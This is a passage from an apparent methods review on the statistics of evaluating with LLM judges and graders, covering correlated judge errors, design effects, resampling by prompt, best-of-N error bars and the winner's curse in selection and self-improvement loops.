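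| N | Grader 1's score for its pick | Grader 2's score for that pick | Quality if both track only length | Quality if both track quality at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.64 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.84 | 0 | 1.40 |

All entries are gains in standard deviations. The two score columns are the same in both cases, and increasing N only makes the apparent improvement larger. A flat curve for grader 2 is more useful because it suggests that at least one of the graders is not measuring quality.

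### Kohli's panel of nine judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested how independent nine language model judges were. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair had 100 human labels, and the most common label counted as correct.

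The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges with average error correlation φ, the effective number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli then simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges voted independently with the same error rates. The simulation used separate error rates for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, since judges can be wrong together simply because an item is hard. A panel of independent judges would have been 94.0% accurate. The real panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best judge alone was 71.8% accurate. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had voted independently.

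Kohli used a permutation test to check whether difficulty alone could explain the correlation. The test shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement, which kept every judge's error rate but removed any other link between judges. Across 10,000 shuffles, the average correlation was 0.060, and none came near the observed 0.391.

Kohli repeated the study on two more sets of sentence pairs and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers.

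| Dataset | Panel | Best judge | Prediction for independent votes | Effective judges | Effective human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main task) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 | 5.79 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 | 4.78 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 | 4.03 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 | – |

People's errors appear to overlap less, but the human figures come from drawing ten labels at random from each item's pool, not from real panels of people. A particular group of annotators could share habits that this random sampling hides.

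Some of the shared errors may also be disputes about the right answer. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items where people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But disputes can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a model family than between families, and the most correlated pair came from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60). Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

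### Other audits of shared errors

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges built from five small open models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 92% accuracy on a RewardBench sample, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

Wrong labels could account for much of that 0.56. Suppose 4% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, and the judges are right 96% of the time with independent errors. Their measured accuracy would be about 92%, and their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.46, because judges who correctly answer a mislabelled item are all marked wrong. Estimating error correlations for very accurate judges therefore requires unusually clean labels.

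Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared three judges from different providers with human votes from Chatbot Arena. All three judges disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of cases. The rate would have been 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. Each case had only one user's vote, so Han and Kim could not separate cases where the judges shared a bias from cases where the user's vote was unusual.

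Their study also tested whether agreement between graders can confirm which of two systems is better. Disagreement helped flag a poor grader's errors, but agreement between good graders did not guarantee a correct verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the human verdict on 22 of 23 pairs of systems, but both were wrong on the same pair, so comparing them did not reveal the error. GPT-6 Luna reached a significant verdict on 14 pairs and was right on 7. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed 6 of the 7 wrong verdicts and kept all 7 right ones, but left 15 of the 23 pairs without a verdict.

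Shared errors also distort significance tests. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but votes on the same pair are not independent. In samples of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found that a test on all the votes gave a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

A low correlation does not guarantee reliable majority decisions either. When Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels so that a subgroup of judges failed together, the panel's majority decisions became less reliable. Yet the correlation among votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, which made the panel look more independent.

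*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts more closely for difficulty. For each pair among 18 models, it estimates how hard a question is from the failures of the other 16, then counts joint failures beyond what that difficulty predicts. It gives more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. The estimated dependence had a rank correlation of 0.51 with how over-generous judges were to particular models. The method will miss a blind spot that all 18 models share, because the affected questions will look hard.

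### Combining weak verifiers

Correlated graders can still be worth combining. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a system that combines reward models and language-model judges. Weaver turns their scores into pass/fail votes, discards poor verifiers, and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. Like Dawid and Skene, it assumes that the votes are independent given whether the answer is correct. It estimates the overall share of correct answers from labels for about 1% of the test questions, sometimes only five to ten.

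Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks when selecting among answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a 14.5% improvement over taking the model's first answer. They checked the selected answers against true labels, so the gain is real even if the independence assumption is false. The weights only need to favour better verifiers.

Kohli's results were much less encouraging. On the main task, a simple majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 70.7% for the Dawid–Skene model and 72.2% for weighting judges by their measured accuracy. One likely reason for the difference is that weighting helps little when judges are about equally good. The error rates of Kohli's judges all lay between 28% and 36%, while the success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points.

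In a test by Kuai and colleagues with three judges, weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's score from 84.7% to 88.1%. Adding penalties for dependence between judges raised it only to 88.2%, so almost all the gain came from the accuracy weighting.

Another approach is to model the shared causes. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats judges' scores as the result of quality plus other hidden factors, such as length or style, that affect several judges at once. On six datasets with numerical scores, this method had the lowest error of those compared. Its largest reduction in error relative to a majority vote was 26.8%, on the UltraFeedback dataset, but the reduction there was only about 9% relative to a plain average of the same scores.

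One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of six datasets with categories or preferences, but which version did better varied by dataset. On one preference dataset, one version scored 69.5% and the other 54.3%, while a majority vote scored 62.6%, so a team would need labels to choose between the versions.

CARE's mathematics separates the hidden factors but does not identify which one is quality. By default, the numerical version treats the strongest shared factor as quality, and for the three graders biased toward length, that factor is length. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when this default may fail. Fifty independent labelled candidates would be enough to reveal the three graders' bias, since a true correlation of 0.6 would be more than four standard errors from zero.

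## Dependence between prompts, candidates and errors

When a grader makes the same mistake on several candidates for a prompt, or when the prompts resemble one another, 1,000 graded candidates can provide only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. Similarly, nine judges can provide only as much information as two independent ones. Standard errors that ignore this dependence are often too small, so noise can be mistaken for a signal.

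### What each test assumes

| Assumption | How it can fail | What relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts are independent draws from the prompts that matter | Several questions concern one passage, or translate one original | Every test or interval meant to hold for new prompts |
| Candidates are independent draws, given the prompt | The model sees its earlier answers, or sampling stops at a high score | The formulas for V_N, the Mann–Whitney variance |
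| The grader's errors on different candidates are independent | Copies of an answer, or answers in one format, get the same wrong verdict | The pooled z-test for J, the Mann–Whitney variance, shuffling single candidates |
| The grader doesn't change or remember between calls | The provider updates the model, or one conversation covers many candidates | Reliability estimates, any comparison of scores from different times |

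The pooled z-test for J needs all four conditions. A test that uses one statistic per prompt needs only the first and last conditions for its error bars, because each prompt's statistic already includes whatever its candidates share.

The first assumption matters less if the team cares only about the prompts it has, as in Wang's example of a driving test with a published list of questions. The second assumption is easier to meet with language models than with people, who, as Wang notes, can't completely forget their earlier thoughts.

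Drift can make a useless judge appear to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose a team grades its correct candidates one week and its incorrect ones the next, and an update in between makes the judge pass 10 percentage points fewer answers of every kind. A useless judge would then have a measured J of 0.1. Grading in random order, with a new conversation for each call, guards against this. Chacón Sartori and García logged a milder case as drift, having used Claude Opus 4.7 as their judge after planning to use version 4.6.

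### Design effect and effective sample size

The intraclass correlation, used earlier to measure how well a grader agrees with itself, also applies to candidates. Here each group is the set of candidates for one prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two candidates in the same group.

Suppose each observation has variance σ² and each group has m members. The variance of a group's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

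mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the m observations were independent, the variance of their sum would be mσ². The ratio of the actual variance to this value is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kohli's calculation for judges used the same formula, with judges in place of candidates.

Extra candidates for the same prompt soon add little information. At ρ = 0.53, eight candidates provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would provide only as much as 1/0.53, or 1.9. If a team can collect 1,000 labels to estimate a pass rate, 125 prompts with eight candidates each would give an effective sample of about 212, while 500 prompts with two each would give about 654.

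Prompts can form groups too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones for Anthropic models. To calculate a clustered standard error, we add up the deviations from the overall mean within each group, square the totals, sum the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of scores. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The design effect is the square of this ratio, about 9.3, so the 9,622 questions estimate the mean score about as precisely as 1,030 independent ones would. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test that translates each question into many languages, but only 1.10 on another reading test, so it is better to measure the correlation than to assume it.

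### Xin's study of verifier errors

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this correlation for verifiers that check mathematics answers. GRPO is a training method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The common argument that averaging over the group dilutes the verifier's mistakes requires those mistakes to be independent.

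The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B generated eight answers to each of 24,998 problems, and rule-based verifiers compared them with stored answers. The correlation between errors within a group of eight answers to the same problem was 0.530, with a 95% interval from 0.500 to 0.560. The design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.530 = 4.71, so each group has an effective size of 1.70 independent answers.

The correlation depended heavily on the form of the answer.

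| Form of answer | Groups | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a unit | 2,444 | −0.001 |
| Stray spaces at the end | 1,723 | 0.093 |
| Small number | 8,648 | 0.381 |
| Fraction | 3,826 | 0.469 |
| Other symbolic expression | 7,550 | 0.586 |
| Square root | 270 | 0.685 |

Errors can be common even when their correlation is near zero. In a human-labelled sample that deliberately included disputed cases, exact text matching was wrong on about 40% of the answers with units. Correlation estimates from few groups are also unstable. The estimate for large numbers was 0.0 with 29 groups and 0.660 with 243.

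Xin stresses that differences in difficulty between prompts could alone produce such a correlation. Suppose a verifier errs on 5% of the answers to four out of five prompts and on 77% of the answers to the rest, and its errors are independent given the prompt. Errors still cluster by prompt, and the pooled correlation is 0.53. Splitting the data by answer form removes only part of this effect, and Xin does not claim to have separated the two causes.

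Xin computed the correlation from verdicts against stored answers, without using the human labels. It is unclear how this distinguishes a mistake by the verifier from a wrong answer by the model. If some wrong answers count as verifier errors, the correlation of 0.530 partly measures how strongly correctness clusters by prompt.

### Pooled rates and contrasts within a prompt

The earlier test of J used 1,000 labelled candidates, 400 of them correct, and found J = 0.1 with z = 3.1. If these candidates came from 125 prompts, eight to each, with a correlation of 0.53 within a prompt, the full design effect would multiply the standard error by √4.71, or 2.17. This would reduce z to about 1.4 and raise the p-value to 0.15, so the team could no longer reject the hypothesis of noise.

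This correction suits a pooled rate, such as the share of all candidates that pass. It can be too large for J, which is a difference between two rates. If the grader is lenient on a whole prompt, perhaps because the prompt is easy, it passes more of both the correct and the incorrect candidates, and the leniency cancels when we subtract one rate from the other.

Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, worked this out for medical trials that compare two groups of patients across several hospitals. The design effect for the difference is approximately

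1 + (S − 1)ρ,

where S measures how unevenly the two groups are spread over the hospitals. With m candidates per prompt and a share p correct overall, S is the variance of the number of correct candidates per prompt, divided by mp(1 − p), the variance that independent coin tosses would give.

| Correct candidates among each prompt's eight | S | Design effect | z for J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four on every prompt | 0.08 | 0.51 | 4.4 |
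| Spread as if by independent tosses | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Clustered, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.86 | 1.9 |
| All eight or none | 8 | 4.71 | 1.4 |

The third row is probably the most realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) ran AI agents 64 times on each question and reports that the intraclass correlation of their success ranged from 0.304 to 0.7355, depending on the model and benchmark.

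In the first row, the ordinary test is too conservative. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* reports that ignoring the groups in a balanced trial multiplies the standard error by 1/√(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.25 a design meant to have 80% power has about 68%.

Errors cancel only if they affect correct and incorrect candidates alike. If all the correct answers to a prompt are fractions that a verifier can't parse, it rejects them all, and no error on the incorrect answers offsets the loss. The checksum grader with four copies of each answer was an extreme case. Its true variance was seven times what shuffling implied.

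Recognising easy prompts raises a grader's pooled J, and no design effect removes that increase. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) discusses a similar case. Heavier babies tend to have higher IQs later, but this may reflect differences between families, so the comparison has to be between siblings.

### Resampling whole prompts

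The bootstrap over prompts, which keeps each prompt's candidates together, handles both cases without requiring estimates of ρ or S. To compute a within-prompt version of J, the team subtracts the two pass rates on each prompt that has both kinds of candidate, then averages the differences.

Resampling whole prompts keeps each prompt's errors together, so the interval is narrow when leniency cancels within prompts and wide when errors come in blocks. Resampling single candidates would break up the blocks and treat the errors as independent again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also treats the prompt as the unit. Where the study had kept only an overall rate for 670 generations, it calculated the interval as if there were 52 observations, one per prompt.

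Repeated runs of a judge on the same question are not independent observations. Fiedler averaged five runs of one judge on each question before bootstrapping. Entering the runs as separate rows would have made the judge's average look more precise than it was, and PPI++ would have given the judge too much weight.

Resampling by group needs enough groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50, and false-positive rates of 8% to 12%, instead of the nominal 5%, for tests with 11 to 20 groups. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that clustered standard errors also give intervals that are too narrow when data are scarce. It recommends a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution.

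Chacón Sartori and García's comparison of evidence-selection methods, which used ten groups of 20 questions in each field, shows how much this matters. Besides the exact sign-flip test, they ran an ordinary bootstrap over groups and a "wild" bootstrap, which randomly reweights each group's result under the null hypothesis and works better with few groups.

| Comparison | Win rate | Ordinary group bootstrap, p | Wild bootstrap, p | Exact sign-flip, p |
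|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection, computer science | 57.4% | 0.025 | 0.052 | 0.059 |
| Greedy selection, materials science | 58.9% | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Diversity-based selection, computer science | 60.1% | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Diversity-based selection, materials science | 61.7% | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.023 |

With the ordinary group bootstrap, two results would have fallen below the threshold of 0.0125, compared with only one with the other two methods. Strong correlation within groups does not seem to be the main reason for the difference from the naive test, and having only ten groups probably mattered more. The standard deviation of win rates between groups was about 12 percentage points, close to the 11 or so expected from 20 independent questions.

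### Duplicates, mixed models and early stopping

#### Near-duplicate candidates

Independent sampling can produce many copies of the same idea. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) had a model suggest concerns about research papers, and only 656 of 5,120 independently sampled suggestions were distinct in meaning. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew 50 responses from each model to each open-ended question, and the average similarity between the embeddings of two responses typically exceeded 0.8.

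A high similarity score, however, is weak evidence of duplication. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that 20% to 32% of response pairs with different ideas also had similarity scores above 0.8 because they answered the same prompt.

Duplicates violate the third assumption, because a grader tends to treat copies alike, but not the second, since independent draws from a narrow distribution will often coincide. Deleting duplicates is a poor remedy if the deployed system won't delete them too. If six of eight candidates are copies of the right answer and the other two are different wrong answers, deduplication lowers the share of correct candidates from 75% to 33%. Keeping the copies and treating each prompt as one observation is better.

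Some samplers avoid repetition by design. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin and Fokkens (2025) had a model list several answers in one pass, or write each new answer after seeing the earlier ones, and got more variety at similar quality. Candidates sampled this way are not independent, so the formula for V_N describes picking from random subsets of the list, which may differ from asking the model for a shorter list and picking from that.

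#### Candidates from different models

Mixing answers from different models adds another kind of group. Malik and colleagues scored answers from eight models to 977 prompts and found that reward models are slightly biased towards answers from the model family they were built on.

Suppose half the candidates come from model A, which is right 60% of the time, and half from model B, which is right 20% of the time. A grader passes 80% of A's answers and 40% of B's, whether they are right or wrong. It then passes 70% of all correct candidates and 53% of all incorrect ones, so J is 0.17. The grader helps choose from the mixture, but J is zero within each model, so it would be useless for best-of-N with A alone. Comparing only candidates that share both a prompt and a model reveals this, as does shuffling labels within those groups.

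#### Sampling that stops at a good score

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses the term "adaptive best-of-n" for rejection sampling, which returns the first candidate to score above a threshold. With this method, the number of candidates per prompt depends on the scores. Statisticians call this dependence informative cluster size. Seaman and colleagues describe an equivalent in toxicology, where the animals most sensitive to a poison may have both more birth defects and smaller litters.

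Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 80% of candidates correct and 80% passing, and half are hard, with 20% correct and 20% passing. Within each prompt, passing is independent of correctness. A system that draws candidates until one passes needs 1.25 draws on average for an easy prompt and 5 for a hard one, so most of the candidates come from hard prompts. Only 32% of all candidates drawn are correct, compared with 50% of those returned, so the grader appears to raise accuracy by 18 percentage points even though it adds nothing.

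The error comes from giving each candidate equal weight instead of each prompt. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* distinguishes the two averages, which generally differ when group size is informative. The average share correct per prompt is still a biased baseline if the grader's scores track correctness, because sampling then tends to stop just after a correct answer. The first candidate drawn for each prompt is a safe baseline, since no score has influenced it. A team can also draw a fixed number of candidates for every prompt and apply the stopping rule afterwards. *Inverse Reasoning Models* compared three stopping rules on the same random orderings of completions.

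### Error bars on a best-of-N curve

The points on a best-of-N curve built from one pool are correlated because the same candidates affect several points. In a pool of 64, the top-scoring candidate is selected from the only subset of 64 and from half of all subsets of 32. If that candidate is wrong, the points at N = 64 and N = 32 both fall. A smooth rise across seven values of N is therefore much weaker evidence than seven independent measurements would be.

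Researchers often compute error bars by repeatedly drawing subsets from a pool of candidates and reporting how much the results vary. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, did this for reward models that select images. They generated 50 images per prompt, drew 200 random subsets for each subset size n, and measured how often the selected image matched its prompt on the GenEval benchmark. With their own reward model and the generator SD-Turbo, accuracy was 55.4% at n = 4 (standard deviation 1.3 points) and 64.5% at n = 50 (standard deviation zero).

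The zero appears because a pool of 50 has only one subset of 50. Su and colleagues note this and add that their method underestimates the true variance. The method reuses the same prompts and images, so it can't measure how the result would change with different ones, even if it drew 20,000 subsets instead of 200.

If we treat GenEval's 553 prompts as independent draws, the standard error of the accuracy is about 2.1 points at n = 4 and 2.0 points at n = 50. Redrawing subsets therefore missed more than a third of this error at n = 4 and all of it at n = 50.

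This affects the comparison between reward models. Su and colleagues report that their reward model's lead over the strongest baseline exceeds two standard deviations from n = 16 onward with SD-Turbo. But the standard deviation shrinks towards zero as n approaches 50, so near n = 50 almost any lead would pass that test. At n = 50 their model leads the next best by 2.1 points. The 95% margin for that lead would be about 3.7 points if the two models' choices differed in correctness on 20% of prompts. Their model also did well with three other image generators, which is better evidence, although those results probably come from the same prompts.

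A sounder method is to resample whole prompts, each with its full pool of 50 images, and recalculate the entire curve each time with the exact weights for sorted candidates. The points then rise and fall together, as they would in a new experiment. To compare two reward models, the team should use the same resampled prompts for both and record the difference, so that the effect of prompt difficulty common to both models cancels out. In Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference between two models from 6 points to 4. Averaging many answers per problem as well reduces it to between 1 and 2.

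## Using the same scores to select and to evaluate

If a team picks the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and then uses the same scores to report the winners' quality, the result is too high on average. Adding prompts does not correct this, and error bars do not reveal it, because they show how far an estimate may vary around its average, not whether that average is right.

### The winner's curse

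Suppose that, for a given prompt, a candidate's score is its quality plus an independent error, S = R + e, and that R and e are normally distributed. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores and w the share of their variance that comes from error.

1. A candidate that scores d points above the mean is on average only (1 − w) × d points better than the mean. The other w × d points are lucky error.
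2. The highest of N scores is on average σ × m_N above the mean, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, or 1.77 for N = 16.
3. The winner's score therefore overstates its quality by w × σ × m_N on average.

This overstatement is the winner's curse. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, the best of 16 candidates scores 17.7 points above the mean. If the grader is half noise, about 8.8 points of that lead are error and the rest is real. If the grader is all noise, the winning score is the same, but every score is the average quality plus an error, so w = 1 and the whole 17.7 points is error.

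Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, point out that the size of the curse depends on whether the winning score is compared with the quality of the winner or of the best candidate. With the half-noise grader, the winning score overstates the winner's quality by about 9 points. The best of the 16 candidates is on average about 4 points better than the one the grader picks, a loss known as regret, so the winning score overstates the best candidate's quality by only about 5 points.

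### Fresh noise and fixed error

Scoring the winner a second time removes error that changes from call to call (fresh noise), but not error that stays the same whenever the grader sees the same candidate (fixed error), such as a preference for long answers. The table shows average points above the mean for the winner among 16 candidates, again with a standard deviation of 10.

| Source of the variance in scores | Winning score | Second score | Quality |
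|---|---|---|---|
| Half quality, half fresh noise | 17.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Half quality, half fixed error | 17.7 | 17.7 | 8.8 |
| Half fixed error, half fresh noise | 17.7 | 8.8 | 0 |
| All fresh noise | 17.7 | 0 | 0 |
| All fixed error, as with the checksum grader | 17.7 | 17.7 | 0 |

In the first row, the second score equals the winner's quality, but the third row has the same two scores and no gain in quality. The fall from the first score to the second measures only the share of fresh noise, which is one minus the grader's reliability, so a fresh score tests only whether the grader's results are repeatable. If the fresh score falls all the way back to the mean, the team can reject the grader. If it stays high, the team still needs an outside measure of quality, as with any check that doesn't use labels.

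The curse can arise even without random noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that predicts outcomes accurately almost everywhere but is far too optimistic in a region with little data. The option with the best prediction lies in that region, so its prediction is badly wrong even if the team splits its sample.

### Holdout evaluation for best-of-N

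When fresh noise is the problem, *Holdout Best-of-N* describes how a team that has scored every candidate several times can select and evaluate with different scores, without making more calls. With three scores per candidate, the team picks the winner by the average of scores 1 and 2 and records the winner's score 3. It repeats this with score 1 held out and then score 2, and averages the three recorded scores. Within each split, it can average the winner's held-out score over all subsets of N candidates, using the same weights that give the best-of-N curve from a sorted pool.

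If the calls are independent and the grader does not change, this estimate is unbiased for the winner's long-run average score from that grader. However, it applies only to selection with two scores per candidate, and selection with three may give a different result. Using more scores can even make selection worse. In one example from the paper, two candidates have true averages of 0 and 0.5, and each score is off by exactly 1 in either direction. The winner's expected true average is 0.375 when selecting by one score and 0.344 when selecting by the average of two.

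The team cannot avoid holding scores back. *Holdout Best-of-N* proves that, with K scores per candidate, an unbiased estimate from those scores alone is possible only if the selector uses fewer than K. The simplest case shows why. Suppose a grader passes two candidates with probabilities a and b, and the team has one verdict on each. Picking by those verdicts, with ties broken at random, gives a winner whose expected pass rate is

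(a + b)/2 + (a − b)²/2.

This expression contains a². With one verdict per candidate, the average of any formula can contain a only to the first power, so no such formula is unbiased for every a and b. Two verdicts on the first candidate are both passes with probability a², which makes an unbiased estimate possible. In general, K scores allow powers up to K, while selecting with J scores requires power J + 1.

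One extra call is enough to get around this limit. The team selects with all its scores, then scores the winner once more.

Removing the bias without extra calls usually makes the estimate less precise. For two equally good candidates with 16 scores each and normal noise, the holdout estimate has 1.9 times the mean squared error of reporting the higher average. With 100 scores each, the ratio is 3.2. In the worst case, the holdout error shrinks as 1/√K if the selector uses all but one score, and as 1/K if it uses a fixed number of scores. The error of the best biased estimates also shrinks as 1/K. Holdout was more precise in a simulation with eight equally good candidates and selection among four at a time, where its error was a little over half that of the biased estimate.

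Holding scores back does not remove fixed error, which is common to all of a candidate's scores. In another simulation, fixed error made up 40% of the noise variance, and the noise in a single score had a standard deviation of 0.4. The holdout estimate exceeded the selected candidates' true averages by 0.18. All of the paper's experiments use simulated scores, so how well real judges meet its assumptions is still unknown.

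### Selection noise in self-improvement loops

Some AI systems improve themselves by proposing changes to their own instructions, testing each change on a small set of tasks and keeping it if the score rises. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much such systems overstate their progress. In their main experiments, Qwen2.5 models wrote four new versions of an instruction in each round, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 tasks not used for selection.

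With 16 selection tasks, the final score exceeded accuracy on the unused tasks by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The error comes from the choice of tasks. A rewrite may happen to suit the 16 tasks used to select it, and testing it on them again would mostly repeat the error, so the team needs to test it on new tasks.

The winner's curse formula, extended to account for the rule that a rewrite must beat the current instruction, was accurate on average. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 tasks, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points and the observed overstatement was 9.1, although it was off by several points in individual settings. The formula does not cover later rounds, in which the loop reuses the same tasks.

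Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a published prompt optimiser that keeps the program with the best validation score. The table shows GEPA's gains, in percentage points, with 16 validation tasks.

| Starting point | Task | Gain on validation tasks | Gain on unused tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial program | Classifying questions (TREC) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Initial program | Sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
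| Initial program | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA's own best program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA's own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |

GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these figures do not count against them. The first row shows that the true gain can be large even when the score badly overstates it.

Stricter rules for accepting changes did not reliably beat the simple rule over whole runs. Hu and Tang tried significance tests, a threshold based on earlier runs, and a rule that required a rewrite to win on both halves of the selection set. A small audit measured progress more accurately. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, with about a tenth as much evaluation as the loop itself used. That error is still too large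 to confirm a gain of a few points.

### Bounds on the winner's bias

A team can also put an upper bound on the bias without assuming normal errors. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) consider options with unbiased scores whose variances add up to V. They prove that, on average, the highest score exceeds the true value of the best option by at most c × √V, where c depends on how the errors are related.

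| Errors in the options' scores | c | c for M = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | √((M − 1)/(2M)) | 0.66 |
| No pair negatively correlated | (M − 1)/M | 0.88 |
| Any dependence | √((M − 1)/M) | 0.94 |

They tested the bound on eight configurations of one Qwen2.5 model, which differed in temperature, whether the prompt included worked examples, and whether the model reasoned step by step. All eight answered the same 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark. Each measured accuracy had a standard error of about 6.0 points, so √V = √(8 × 6.0²) ≈ 17 points and the ceiling is about 14.9 points.

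The actual overstatement was much smaller, averaging 3.09 points over 20,000 random draws of questions. Viakhirev and colleagues calculate it as the winner's score minus the true accuracy of the best configuration. The winner's true accuracy was on average 0.44 points lower than the best configuration's, so its score overstated its own accuracy by about 3.5 points.

In the shared design, all eight configurations answer the same questions, giving 64 answers each. Giving each configuration its own eight questions instead, for 64 answers in total, raised the overstatement from 3.09 to 18.87 points. Fewer questions make each score noisier. Sharing questions also helps because an easy set raises all eight scores together and gives no configuration an advantage.

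The ceiling is too loose to serve as a correction. In the middle half of the study's shared-question cases, it was 4.5 to 11.7 times the actual overstatement. If errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average overstatement of the best of K options is at most s × √(2 ln K), where s is the standard deviation of the error. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) applies this bound to a search over the software around an AI agent. With one run per candidate, s was 0.023, so the score of the best of 30 candidates could be overstated by up to 0.06 on average. Averaging four runs per candidate halves this bound. That paper also re-measured its single-run winners before reporting them.

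### Choosing among graders, prompts and values of N

Even with labels from people or unit tests, the curse applies if a team uses the same labels to choose a grader and to report its performance. Suppose the team tries 20 judge prompts on 1,000 independent labelled candidates, 400 of them correct, and all 20 prompts are useless. Each measured J has a standard error of 0.032. If the errors are independent, the highest measured J will be 0.06 on average, above the 0.05 that counted as useful in the earlier equivalence test, and there is a 64% chance that at least one prompt passes a 5% test.

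The simplest remedy is to choose the judge prompt on half the data and test it on the other half, keeping all candidate responses to the same task prompt in the same half. The chosen judge's J on the second half then averages zero, as it should, but the standard error rises to 0.046. Cross-fitting recovers some precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two results. Because a different judge prompt may be chosen on each half, the average measures how well choosing on 500 labels works rather than how well any one judge performs.

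Splitting also leaves less data for making the choice. In simulations of experiments with two options, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were equal or nearly equal, while the uncorrected estimate did best when they differed greatly. Using all the data was best for picking the better option without estimating its value.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that tools for building judges rarely separate the data used to adjust a judge from the data used to validate it. The resulting bias may be modest. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven models on MMLU-Pro, and the winning prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on the questions used to select it. Part of that difference is a real benefit of choosing a better prompt,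 because the reference weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally. The winner's score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the score from choosing the top prompt on one half of the questions and testing it on the other.

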